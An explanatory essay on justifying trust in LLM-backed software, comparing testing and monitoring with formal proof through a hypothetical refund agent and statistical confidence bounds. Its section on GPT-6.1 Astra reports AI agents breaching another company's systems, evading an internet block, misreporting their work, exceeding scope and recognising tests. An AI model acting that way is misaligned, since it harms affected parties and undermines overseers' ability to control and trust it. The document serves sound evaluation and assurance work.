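# Operational evidence and formal proof as grounds for trusting software built on AI models

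## Two ways to justify relying on software that contains an AI model

Much new software contains an AI model. *Model-backed software* is any program that gets some of its outputs or decisions from a trained AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), which writes text by predicting likely continuations. The program sends text to the model, gets text back, and uses the reply, for example to answer a customer or start a payment.

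Anyone who deploys software that contains an AI model needs a reason to believe that it will behave acceptably. One way to get operational evidence is to test the program, release it to a few users, keep measuring, and withdraw it if the measurements get worse. The other approach, formal proof, is to write down exactly what the program must never do and prove mathematically that it never does it.

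Engineers have used both operational evidence and formal proof on conventional software for decades. LLMs make the choice between them harder, because the same input can lead to different outputs (*non-determinism*) and because no programmer wrote the rules for turning inputs into outputs. Some practitioners conclude that only testing and monitoring are realistic for such software. Advocates of formal verification, which proves properties of programs, reply that testing can't justify enough confidence for dangerous uses.

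### The refund agent

A hypothetical online shop wants to hand its customer service to an *agent*, a program in which an LLM can act by calling other software. The agent would handle 10,000 requests a day. It could look up an order, write a reply, and pay a refund of up to €200 without human approval. Larger refunds would go to an employee.

If every request ended in the maximum refund, the shop would pay out €2 million in a day, but nobody expects that. More plausibly, the agent would wrongly pay one request in a thousand. That would mean ten bad refunds a day, costing at most €2,000, which the owner might accept to avoid running a night shift. The owner would be less willing to accept a customer finding wording that makes the agent pay every time and posting it on a forum.

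To justify switching it on, the shop needs grounds to believe that the agent will meet at least two requirements of different kinds. The agent must not pay a refund above €200 without human approval, and it should give refunds to the customers who are entitled to them. A programmer can state the €200 limit in a line of code, but entitlement depends on whether the parcel arrived broken, whether the photo shows that parcel, and what the returns policy means by "unused".

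### Specification, proof, evaluation, assurance

A *specification* is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) distinguishes the requirement, which states what people want in the language of the world, from the specification, which is written in the language of the machine. She retells an example from a chemical plant, where the requirement said that if a fault occurred, the computer should leave all controlled variables as they were. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant software values such as the setting of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that added catalyst. The program left the valve as it was, and the reactor overheated. A proof that the code met the programmers' reading of the requirement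 would still have been valid.

A *proof of correctness* is a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, describes how programmers usually produce one. They write the specification in a formal language, using a tool such as Lean or Isabelle, and then prove that the code always satisfies it, even in odd cases that no tester thought of.

An *evaluation* is a planned test of a system's behaviour, with a rule for scoring the result. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals*, a guide for web programmers, describes evals as tests for AI features. The shop could take 5,000 old requests, have experienced staff decide the right refund for each, run the agent on all of them, and count a failure wherever the agent's amount differs from the staff's. Some people use the word more narrowly, for a test that gives early warning that a model is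 approaching a dangerous capability. El Filali and Bedar (2026) quote such a definition in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, but most of their paper concerns the broader sense, which is the one the shop needs.

Proofs and evaluations both serve a wider activity called *assurance*. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines system assurance as the process of ensuring that a system meets requirements such as safety, security and reliability. This process usually produces an *assurance case*, a structured argument with the evidence attached. Engineers call it a *safety case* when the argument is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

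One assurance record can hold both kinds of support. Shaw proposes that engineers record the value of each property they care about, how credible that value is, and where it came from, such as a requirement, a measurement, a proof or someone's judgement. For the refund agent, they might record that unapproved refunds above €200 never happen, with high credibility and a proof as the source. They might also record a wrong-refund rate of 3 in 1,000, with medium credibility and the test on old requests as the source.

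### What each kind of justification covers

A formal proof establishes that every output the program could produce meets the specification, for every input the proof's assumptions allow, including inputs nobody has tried. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, one of the main advocates of proof, said that an AI system that writes verified code must achieve correctness "for all cases – not just test cases".

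An evaluation tests the program on particular inputs x₁ to xₙ, drawn from some source, and counts the failures, k. The fraction k/n estimates how often the program fails on inputs from that source. If the shop's agent gets 15 of the 5,000 old requests wrong, the estimated failure rate is 0.3% for requests that resemble the old ones.

A proof is either valid or not, so running the checker again only guards against an error in the checking. Operational evidence comes in degrees and accumulates. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy by engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks, treats a single passing run as weak evidence and a consistent pattern of high scores over several weeks as strong evidence. It also stresses that evidence goes stale, because the company that hosts the model can update it without notice. A program that passes today may therefore fail tomorrow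 even though nobody changed its code.

The surroundings can change too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. One can reasonably infer that the car probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. But if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the inference may no longer hold, and the million-mile record would not show this.

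A proof doesn't weaken with time in this way, but it can still stop justifying the shop's reliance on the software. Suppose the shop proves that its payment function never sends more than €200 without an approval code. That theorem stays true however many new phrasings fraudsters invent. If the marketing team then lets the agent hand out gift vouchers, which go through different code, the theorem is still true, but it no longer covers everything the shop cares about, because the shop had assumed that all money leaves through the payment function. The shop can write down such assumptions beforehand and check each change against them. Relying on a test record usually means assuming that tomorrow's requests will resemble yesterday's, and it's much harder to notice when that assumption fails.

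Formal proof, like operational evidence, can involve probability. A *formal guarantee* is a proved statement that something never happens, or that its probability stays below a bound, relative to a specification and a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues accept either form. A proved bound of 1% is deduced from the world model, whereas the shop's 0.3% comes from counting.

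Greig Cowan, who works on AI and data science in industry, calls the two grounds for trusting a program logical and empirical. *Proof-based assurance* is a reasonably clear name for the logical one, which justifies relying on a system by proving that it meets a specification under stated assumptions. The empirical practice has no settled name. Badagi and colleagues call it continuous risk reduction. El Filali and Bedar describe evaluation as a measurement discipline whose results feed directly into decisions about deployment, rollback and how much autonomy to grant. "Operational model" is a descriptive label, not a standard term, for treating evaluation as evidence that people gather before and during use and tie to decisions to release, restrict or withdraw the software. "Model" here means a way of working, not the AI model.

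The operational model has its own unsolved problem, which is how to produce stable and reproducible evidence. There is often no single right answer to compare an LLM's output with, so teams use a second LLM to grade the first, and both are non-deterministic. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, lists this problem as an open question.

### Who argues for and against proof

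Among the critics, Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool for randomised testing of Python programs that he estimates has about a million users. He set out his objections in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Despite the title, he says that he is not against formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, and that he speaks for himself and not for his employer. Andrew Dickson made a longer case in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Among the advocates, Max Tegmark of MIT and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research wrote in an early paper that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability at any task). In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.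 Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, as did David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann. Dalrymple launched the £59 million research programme described on the *Safeguarded AI* page of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and is now the programme's technical advisor. Ammann directs the programme and answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

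### Impossible, too expensive, or not enough

This argument often mixes three claims about proof. The strongest is that proof about model-backed software is impossible. A weaker claim is that it is possible but not worth the cost. The weakest is that proof is useful but never sufficient. Critics who make different claims need different replies. A single worked example refutes the first claim. The second can be settled only by comparing costs separately for each use. Successful proofs, however many, do not refute the third.

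Badagi and colleagues come closest to the impossibility claim when they write that the properties of AI systems "make traditional verification impossible". But they are mostly criticizing the conventional test suite, which expects one output per input and gives a pass/fail verdict. They also describe a passing test suite for deterministic software as a proof of correctness under the tested conditions, a much looser use of "proof" than Kleppmann's. They show that exact-match testing doesn't work when many different replies are acceptable, but their argument has little bearing on theorem-proving.

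A proof can allow for every output the model might produce, so non-determinism alone doesn't rule out proof. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the LLM as a non-deterministic adversary, leaves it unverified, and seeks machine-checkable proofs about what the agent can do whatever the LLM outputs. For the shop, this means assuming that the model may output a request for a million-euro refund at any moment and proving that the payment code would reject it.

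A narrower claim, that proving things about a model's weights is impossible in practice, has much better support. Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights, the billions of numbers that fix a model's behaviour, "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees, and replies that her approach was never meant to prove things about them. Omohundro, in a comment under her post, concedes that proofs about transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs, probably aren't practical.

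Most working engineers would recognise Shaw's argument that perfect software is often not worth its price, because people can handle failures, or even ignore them, for less than it would cost to prevent them. A shop that loses at most €2,000 a day to bad refunds is one example. She adds that the required confidence should rise as the consequences grow and as fewer humans are around to notice trouble, so the same reasoning may favour proof for an agent that moves pension funds. Hatfield-Dodds has a related concern about effort, because he would need convincing that the world model matches the world before he could trust a guarantee. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

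The cost of formal verification may also fall. Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring it into the mainstream, and Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, bets that fleets of AI agents will produce verified software at a speed and scale that human teams can't match. If they are right, the argument from cost will weaken for a growing range of programs. The claim that proof is never sufficient would still stand, because it doesn't depend on cost.

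Both named critics mostly accept that claim. Dickson expects no strong guarantees in the near term about how AI systems behave in the physical world, but he thinks it is worth continuing to develop tools that verify the code of the most powerful systems. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. In a comment under Ammann's reply, he calls it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, which comes close to an impossibility claim about her programme in particular. This is consistent with his support for verified software, because he doubts proofs about the effects of powerful AI on the world, not proofs about ordinary programs.

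Advocates of proof don't claim that it is sufficient. Ammann says that her approach does not promise 100% safety, and she wants to combine it with current methods and with monitoring during use. Omohundro argues that proof is necessary, because a complex system without a formal proof of its safety properties is very likely to be unsafe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, argues that agents in consequential domains need guarantees beyond benchmark results, but acknowledges that the classical techniques are hard to apply to LLMs. Proof could easily be necessary for some uses without being sufficient for any. The remaining dispute is over whether proof is possible at all for the dangerous uses, and whether evidence from testing is good enough where it isn't.

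Ammann doesn't consider her approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety in it formally. That limit applies to the refund agent's conversations with customers, but not to its payments, which go through a function that the shop's own programmers wrote.

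## How evaluation works as evidence gathered before and during use

The shop has to rely on operational evidence to judge whether the agent refunds the right customers. Engineers have relied mainly on such evidence for conventional software too, and in 1996 one of the founders of program proof explained why relying on it had worked better than researchers had expected.

### Why conventional software became reliable

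Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, conceded that errors had not limited the size of programs, although in the 1970s it had seemed reasonable to predict that they soon would. Professional programmers then delivered code with between one and ten errors per thousand lines, and any one error could in principle upset the whole system. By the time Hoare wrote, telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. An analyst had attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but software errors explained only ten or so of them. Two decades later, Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, found that Hoare's question still stood, since systems had grown far larger.

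Hoare answered that programmers had used ordinary engineering methods. They reviewed designs, tested severely, corrected errors in products already in use, and built in more margin than they strictly needed. He also had to explain why testing works, because the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had remarked that tests can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. Part of his explanation is that a good test checks the methods that produced the program. If a team's code passes a severe test at the first attempt, the team probably makes few errors, even in places the test didn't reach.

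Hoare also argued that customers use software in very repetitive ways, so the first tests and the first customers run into nearly all the errors that matter, and programmers fix those. The remaining errors are in parts of the software that almost nobody uses. He estimated that a mature system might contain half a million of them, each so unlikely to recur that nobody would meet it again for five thousand years.

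Both explanations are weaker for the refund agent. The shop's programmers did not train the LLM, so when a test fails they can change the *prompt*, the instructions that the program sends with every request, but not the training behind the error. Most customers' requests concern late or broken parcels, but the wording varies, and an LLM may respond differently to two wordings of the same complaint. Fraudsters also look for ways to exploit the agent with requests that ordinary customers rarely make.

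Hoare still saw a use for proof. He advised specialists to concentrate on critical areas where tests can miss an error for years before it costs millions, such as the code that recovers a system after a partial failure.

### From a list of harms to a release decision

The shop begins by listing what could go wrong and how often it could tolerate each failure. El Filali and Bedar call this risk assessment and keep it apart from evaluation, which measures whether the failures actually happen. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from the country's AI safety institute, includes examples that fit the refund agent closely: inventing a refund policy, processing the wrong refund, claiming to have done something it hasn't, and exceeding its permitted boundaries. The owner, the head of customer service and the programmers might agree on these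 limits:

| Harm | Limit | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refund above €200 without approval | None | A fraudster could repeat it |
| Refund to a customer who isn't entitled to it | 1 in 1,000 requests | Costs at most €2,000 a day |
| Refusal or underpayment of an entitled customer | 5 in 1,000 requests | The customer can appeal to staff |
| Message announcing a refund that the agent never paid | 1 in 1,000 requests | Staff can pay it later |

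Once the list is written, the owner can decide whether the agent is worth testing. The worst mistake at this stage is to leave something off the list. If nobody considers that the agent might give one customer another customer's address, no later step will measure it.

The 5,000 old requests then supply most of the test cases. Singapore AISI recommends test data that reflect the system's purpose, cover its failure modes and include actual patterns of use, including malicious use. The old requests reflect the system's purpose well but cover malicious use poorly, because customers wrote them to human staff. The programmers therefore add invented cases, such as a message from someone posing as the shop's manager. They also need a realistic setting, with a copy of the order database and a payment tool that moves no money. The test also risks being unfair, because if the staff who chose the right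 answers knew a rule that nobody gave to the agent, the score would partly measure guesswork.

Somebody also has to decide how to grade the answers. A few lines of code can compare the amount the agent paid with the amount staff chose. Judging whether a reply misstates the returns policy takes a person or a second LLM, and the second LLM's grades can be noisy. Saberidokht, in *From weeks to a day*, reports that at Airbnb the same grading model's scores drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, when the improvements the engineers were looking for were only 1% to 3%. The engineers now store each grade and reuse it whenever the same output recurs. This makes two versions of a system comparable, but it also preserves any mistakes in the original grades.

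Human answers are noisy too. If two experienced employees disagree about 1 request in 50, the shop can't measure an error rate of 1 in 1,000 by treating one employee's answer as correct. It needs several people to settle the disputed cases first.

Because the LLM is non-deterministic, the programmers run every case several times, say five. Two versions of the agent can have the same average failure rate but differ in an important way. One might fail every time on the same 15 requests out of 5,000, while another might fail one time in five on 75 requests, so both have an average failure rate of 0.3%. The first version gives the programmers 15 definite faults to investigate. With the second, a customer with no right to a refund could keep asking, and with a one in five chance each time, would get one within five attempts about two times in three. El Filali and Bedar therefore treat variability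 as a signal in its own right, and consider that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even with a strong average. Repeating the same cases adds no new kinds of request, so 25,000 runs on 5,000 requests are weaker evidence than runs on 25,000 different requests.

The shop should set its release thresholds before anyone sees the results, or people will be tempted to move them. Singapore AISI describes two ways to set them. For some failures, a single case in testing is enough to block release until the developers have fixed it and tested again. Where nobody can name an absolute limit, the shop can compare the agent with its previous version or with human staff. Suppose 4 of the 15 wrong amounts in the shop's test were overpayments and 11 were underpayments. Four overpayments in 5,000 is 0.8 per 1,000, which is within the limit of 1. But two more would have exceeded the limit,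 so a cautious owner would let the agent go live only on a small scale.

### From live requests back to the test set

Engineers call such a limited start a *canary release*. With 2% of the traffic, the agent handles 200 requests a day, and staff can check every one. If it paid the maximum each time, the loss would be €40,000 a day instead of €2 million. After two weeks the shop has 2,800 checked requests and can increase the agent's share, keep it the same or go back to testing. Airbnb releases small corrections to its models in this way and can withdraw them automatically. Two weeks may not be typical, though. A trial in October would include few returns of Christmas presents, and people have little reason to share a trick for cheating the agent on a forum while only one request in fifty reaches it.

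Once the agent handles all requests, staff can no longer check everything. The shop can track figures that cover every request, such as the total refunded per hour, and have staff check a random sample of perhaps 200 requests a day. It needs the sample because a customer whom the agent wrongly refused will complain, but one who received €80 by mistake probably won't. A shop that watched only complaints could conclude that its agent was too strict, loosen the prompt, and never notice the additional mistaken refunds.

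The staff also need to know which observations count as an *incident*, meaning an event that somebody must act on at once. The shop might include any unapproved refund above €200, an hour in which refunds reach double their usual total, and three wrongful refunds in a day to customers who used similar wording, and name the person to call for each. Definitions that are too broad set off so many alarms that staff stop checking them. If the shop waits until something has happened to write the definitions, the people responsible have a motive to word them so that the event doesn't count.

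After an incident the shop can return to the previous version, lower the agent's limit to €50, require approval for every refund, or switch the agent off. It needs to respond quickly as well as detect the problem quickly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an OpenAI agent in training got round a block on internet access on 20 September 2026. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. In that time the shop would receive about 1,000 requests, and paying the maximum refund on each would cost about €200,000 in total. Because the shop introduced the agent to avoid running a night shift, there may be nobody to take over at three in the morning.

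Finally, the programmers turn each failure into a new test. In 1996 Hoare described the same practice for large systems, where the tests run after every change include all those that caught earlier bugs, especially bugs that customers found, because a later change can easily bring the same bug back. These *regression tests* protect against known failures, but the shop should not use them to estimate how often the agent fails, because a set full of past failures no longer resembles ordinary traffic. It needs a separate random sample for that estimate, and should refresh it. Programmers may also adjust the prompt until it passes the exact wording in the test but fails on the next variation. Hoare's remedy for a similar problem was to write more tests than anyone could run and pick some at random at the last minute.

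### Error budgets

The limits in the shop's table also set how much failure it will accept before it stops changing the agent. Engineers at Google developed a practical form of this idea for online services and described it in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Perfect reliability costs too much, so a team agrees on a target, for example that a service should be available 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is its *error budget*, which comes to 43 minutes in a 30-day month. While budget remains, developers may keep releasing new features. When they have used it up, they stop releasing and work on reliability. The budget gives developers, who want to release features, and operators, who want stability, a single number to negotiate over.

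The refund agent handles 300,000 requests in 30 days, so an error budget of 1 in 1,000 allows 300 wrongful refunds. These are harder to track than server outages, which are easy to detect automatically, because a wrongful refund looks like any other refund until somebody checks it. If staff check 6,000 requests a month, each wrongful refund they find represents about 50. Finding six would give an estimate of 300, exactly the budget, but chance could easily produce three or nine at the same true error rate.

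A budget also counts all errors equally, so three hundred refunds to people using the same trick use up as much of it as three hundred unrelated mistakes about damaged parcels. The unrelated mistakes are a normal part of running the shop, but the refunds are the start of a larger problem. The shop therefore keeps harms with a limit of "none" outside the budget and counts clusters of similar errors separately.

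### What time adds and takes away

If nothing changes, the evidence improves as the shop checks another 200 requests every day. Quadrupling the number of checks roughly halves the uncertainty in the estimated error rate. Live use also brings requests that nobody foresaw. In an O'Reilly article, consultants describe an education company, a composite of several real clients, that built a tool for searching its course material. One of the consultants asked the tool which documents it had access to. Many users ask this, but few engineers prepare for it, and such tools usually answer badly. A change to the prompt fixed the problem once the question had exposed it.

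Changes to the agent or its surroundings make earlier evidence less relevant. Hoare saw a similar pattern in conventional software, where customers' error reports fall to a low, steady level and then rise sharply when a new version is released. With an LLM, a much smaller change can have this effect. Saberidokht repeats a rule that machine-learning engineers have used for a decade, "changing anything changes everything". For example, adding a sentence about broken glassware to the prompt may alter how the agent treats late parcels.

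How much of the shop's record remains useful depends on what changed. The record covers what customers send and how the agent responds. When the hosting company replaces the LLM, the recorded responses lose most of their value, but the shop can run the new version on the old requests overnight. When the customers change, for instance because the shop starts selling phones, the old requests no longer represent the new ones, and only new traffic will help. A new tool, such as gift vouchers, creates failures that no old request could have triggered.

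Replaying old requests is also limited in longer conversations, because a customer's second message was a reply to the old version, and the new version may have written something else. The shop then has to simulate the customer or go back to a canary release. *Operational evidence* for robots has the same problem, but there it is more dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against assuming that evidence from one configuration, body or set of tasks remains valid after a material change. It includes controlled updates and renewed validation in trustworthiness, as well as monitoring.

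### Writing the evidence up as a safety case

By this point the shop has test scores, logs, samples and a table of limits, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether they support any conclusion. A safety case arranges them into an argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the common division into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an artefact such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

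The shop's main claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe for refunds of up to €200 when it uses a named version of the LLM, a named prompt and a fixed set of tools. One claim for each harm in the table would support it. A proof could again support the claim about unapproved refunds, and the old requests, the two weeks of limited traffic and the daily samples could support the claim about wrongful refunds. The writer has to explain why results from past requests bear on future ones, which is often the weakest part of the case.

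With a one-time certificate, an inspector examines a lift and signs a form, and everyone assumes the lift stays the same until the next inspection. According to Lee and colleagues, traditional safety cases in aviation, rail and nuclear power work similarly. Engineers validate a design against fixed requirements, and the justification then changes little until the next design change or round of certification. AI systems undermine this approach in several ways. People discover some of what a model can do only after training it or putting it to use. Often there is no settled right answer, so people argue instead that the system is no worse than what it replaced. And when the model belongs to another company, the system's owner can't keep it from changing.

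If the shop kept revising the refund agent's safety case after release, it would attach conditions to each claim. The claim about wrongful refunds might lapse when the monthly error budget runs out, when the host changes the LLM, or when the shop adds a category of goods. The owner would then have to gather new evidence or narrow the claim, perhaps to refunds of €50. The revised case would give staff a reason to stop relying in June on a test the agent passed in March, whereas a certificate would only record the pass.

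Researchers have begun to automate this. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the case after each round of testing, a tool that a government body or accredited outsider uses to check the case, and a registry of approved versions. They test this approach on a government system for evaluating tenders. Zhao proposes more automatic control in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record containing the property tested, a description, the metric, the value, a link to the test log and the test conditions. Before each release, a program compares the records with the company's safety policy and blocks the release if they fall short. A prototype did this for a system that looks up documents before it answers.

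Automatic gates prevent people from forgetting a check or approving a release under pressure, but they depend on the numbers they are given. Zhao calls the records "formal safety assertions", but most of them are still test results. The rules for combining them aren't necessarily proven. One example takes two image classifiers with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and gives the pair the lower score as a conservative estimate. If the two fail on different images and the system needs both to agree, the pair could be right on as few as 40% of images. So far, this work on continuous assurance consists mostly of designs and small demonstrations, and finding out whether it prevents harm would take a long record of real use.

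### What law and official guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act makes some of this evaluation compulsory. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out *post-market monitoring*. They must plan how to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that it still complies with the Act. Article 17 requires a quality management system, and El Filali and Bedar point out that this implies repeatable evaluation. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act gives little guidance on what these protocols and tools are.

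The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet because an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety law already covers, such as toys. The refund agent probably belongs to neither group, so its owner would monitor it out of self-interest.

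The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which treats testing and evaluation as a core activity throughout a system's life. NIST calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools under the heading "Measure", but it doesn't define how much evaluation is enough. El Filali and Bedar attribute this to the speed of the field, which would soon make detailed rules out of date. Without such rules, a company largely chooses the error rate it measures itself against.

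### How tests stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went through much of this loop in public in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation, and OpenAI built a new test from the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI also rehearsed the release on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming agent. Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to Astra's system card, the testing report OpenAI published with the model.

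A perfect score on a test built from one incident is narrow evidence. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain in simulations. This finding and OpenAI's 0% result can both be true, because the tests set different tasks. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result might have expected Astra to be less likely than Sol to carry out such attacks.

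On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on reporting its work to the user. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the press accounts don't identify.

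OpenAI applied this comparative threshold even though it meant giving up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference. Jain spoke of a trade-off, which Mint describes as a choice between making a model more persistent on hard tasks and making sure that it doesn't act without permission. Because the model wasn't worse in every respect, a single average over all of OpenAI's tests could have hidden the problem.

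Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company, which had paused training its most capable models after the September incident, had since cut off their internet access and resumed training. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In passages that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. However, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

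GPT-6.1 had fallen short on two points, one of which was reporting to the user. A new version can improve on a version the developer shelved and still be worse, on a given point, than the version customers already use. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading, partly for this reason, and concludes that a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is probably worse than its predecessor.

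## How much a record of passed tests can show

A 0% failure rate, like GPT-6 Astra's on the test that OpenAI built from the Hugging Face break-in, is much weaker evidence after 30 runs than after 30,000. Simple arithmetic shows how much weaker. Suppose the refund agent would wrongly pay a fraction p of all requests, and the shop tests it on n requests that have nothing to do with each other. The agent gets any one of them right with probability 1 − p, so it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does, the shop wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves

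(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the agent wrongly pays at most 0.1% of requests. That is up to ten wrongful refunds a day, the most the owner was willing to accept. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a test of this size would come out clean less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.1%, because that chance also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before testing.

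Raising the confidence level to 99% takes about 4,600 clean tests instead of 3,000, but showing a lower failure rate can take far more. To show a rate below one in a million, the shop needs about 3 million clean requests, or 300 days of the agent's entire traffic. That assumes somebody checks every request, which would take 41 years at 200 checks a day.

### Failures in the test and failures the grader misses

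A good agent can easily spoil a clean record. If its true rate is 1 in 3,000, three times better than the owner requires, it still has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. The shop therefore needs to know what it can claim after one. It now looks for the largest p that would produce at most one failure 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

If one of n tests fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 4.74/n. After 3,000 tests with one failure, the rate could therefore be as high as 0.16%, or 16 wrongful refunds a day in a system that handles 10,000 requests daily.

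The same method gives an upper bound of about 9.15/n for four failures. In the shop's test on 5,000 old requests, the agent overpaid four times, or 0.8 per 1,000, which is within the limit of 1 per 1,000. But the test does not show that the agent's true rate is within the limit, because a true rate of 1.8 per 1,000 would also produce four or fewer overpayments one time in twenty.

Grading errors also weaken the evidence. Suppose the grader notices only 80% of wrongful refunds and misses the rest at random. Each request then has a 0.8p chance of producing a failure that the grader notices, so a clean record shows only that 0.8p is below 3/n, and the upper bound on p rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

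| Result of 3,000 test runs | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Wrongful refunds a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.10% | 10 |
| No failures, grader catches 80% | 0.125% | 12 or 13 |
| One failure | 0.16% | 16 |
| One visible failure, grader catches 80% | 0.20% | 20 |
| No failures, but only 600 different requests, each run five times with identical results | 0.50% | 50 |

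Repeating the whole set of tests until the agent passes them all also invalidates the bound. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests by luck. If the programmers reword the prompt after every failed attempt, and none of the rewording helps, they still have a 50% chance of a clean run by about the fourteenth attempt, even if they use fresh requests each time. A record of the failed attempts is therefore part of the evidence.

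### Repeated runs are not new cases

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the cases are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next. The cases in the table's last row aren't independent. If the agent always treats a given request the same way, running it five times shows no more than running it once, and the shop has 600 cases instead of 3,000.

An LLM's output usually varies somewhat between runs, so a test score depends both on which requests the test includes and on what the LLM happened to write that time. Repeating the test averages out the variation in output but doesn't add new requests. A thousand runs on a complaint about a broken vase measure precisely how a customer service agent handles that complaint, but they give no information about how it handles complaints about late parcels.

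*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the standard remedy to LLM testing, which is to treat all runs of one question as a cluster when calculating the *standard error*, the usual measure of how far chance may have moved an estimate. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, cites Miller for the finding that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one people usually report. Since the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, a test with three times the expected error is only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent cases.

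*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several later refinements of this work. Wang separated the noise caused by the choice of questions from the noise in the answers. Messing found that typical LLM testing pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The paper's own method treats all paraphrases of one question as a single cluster, so 300 complaints reworded by an LLM in ten ways each would count as 300 clusters rather than 3,000 separate tests.

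Miller also explained why two versions of a system should face the same questions. Suppose the shop's current prompt gets 15 of 5,000 requests wrong and a new prompt gets 25 wrong. If we compare only the totals, the gap of ten could easily be chance. But suppose 14 of the requests fail under both prompts. Then 11 fail only under the new prompt and 1 fails only under the old one. If the prompts were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur less than one time in a hundred. Wang found that paired comparisons like this can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

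### What else the bound assumes

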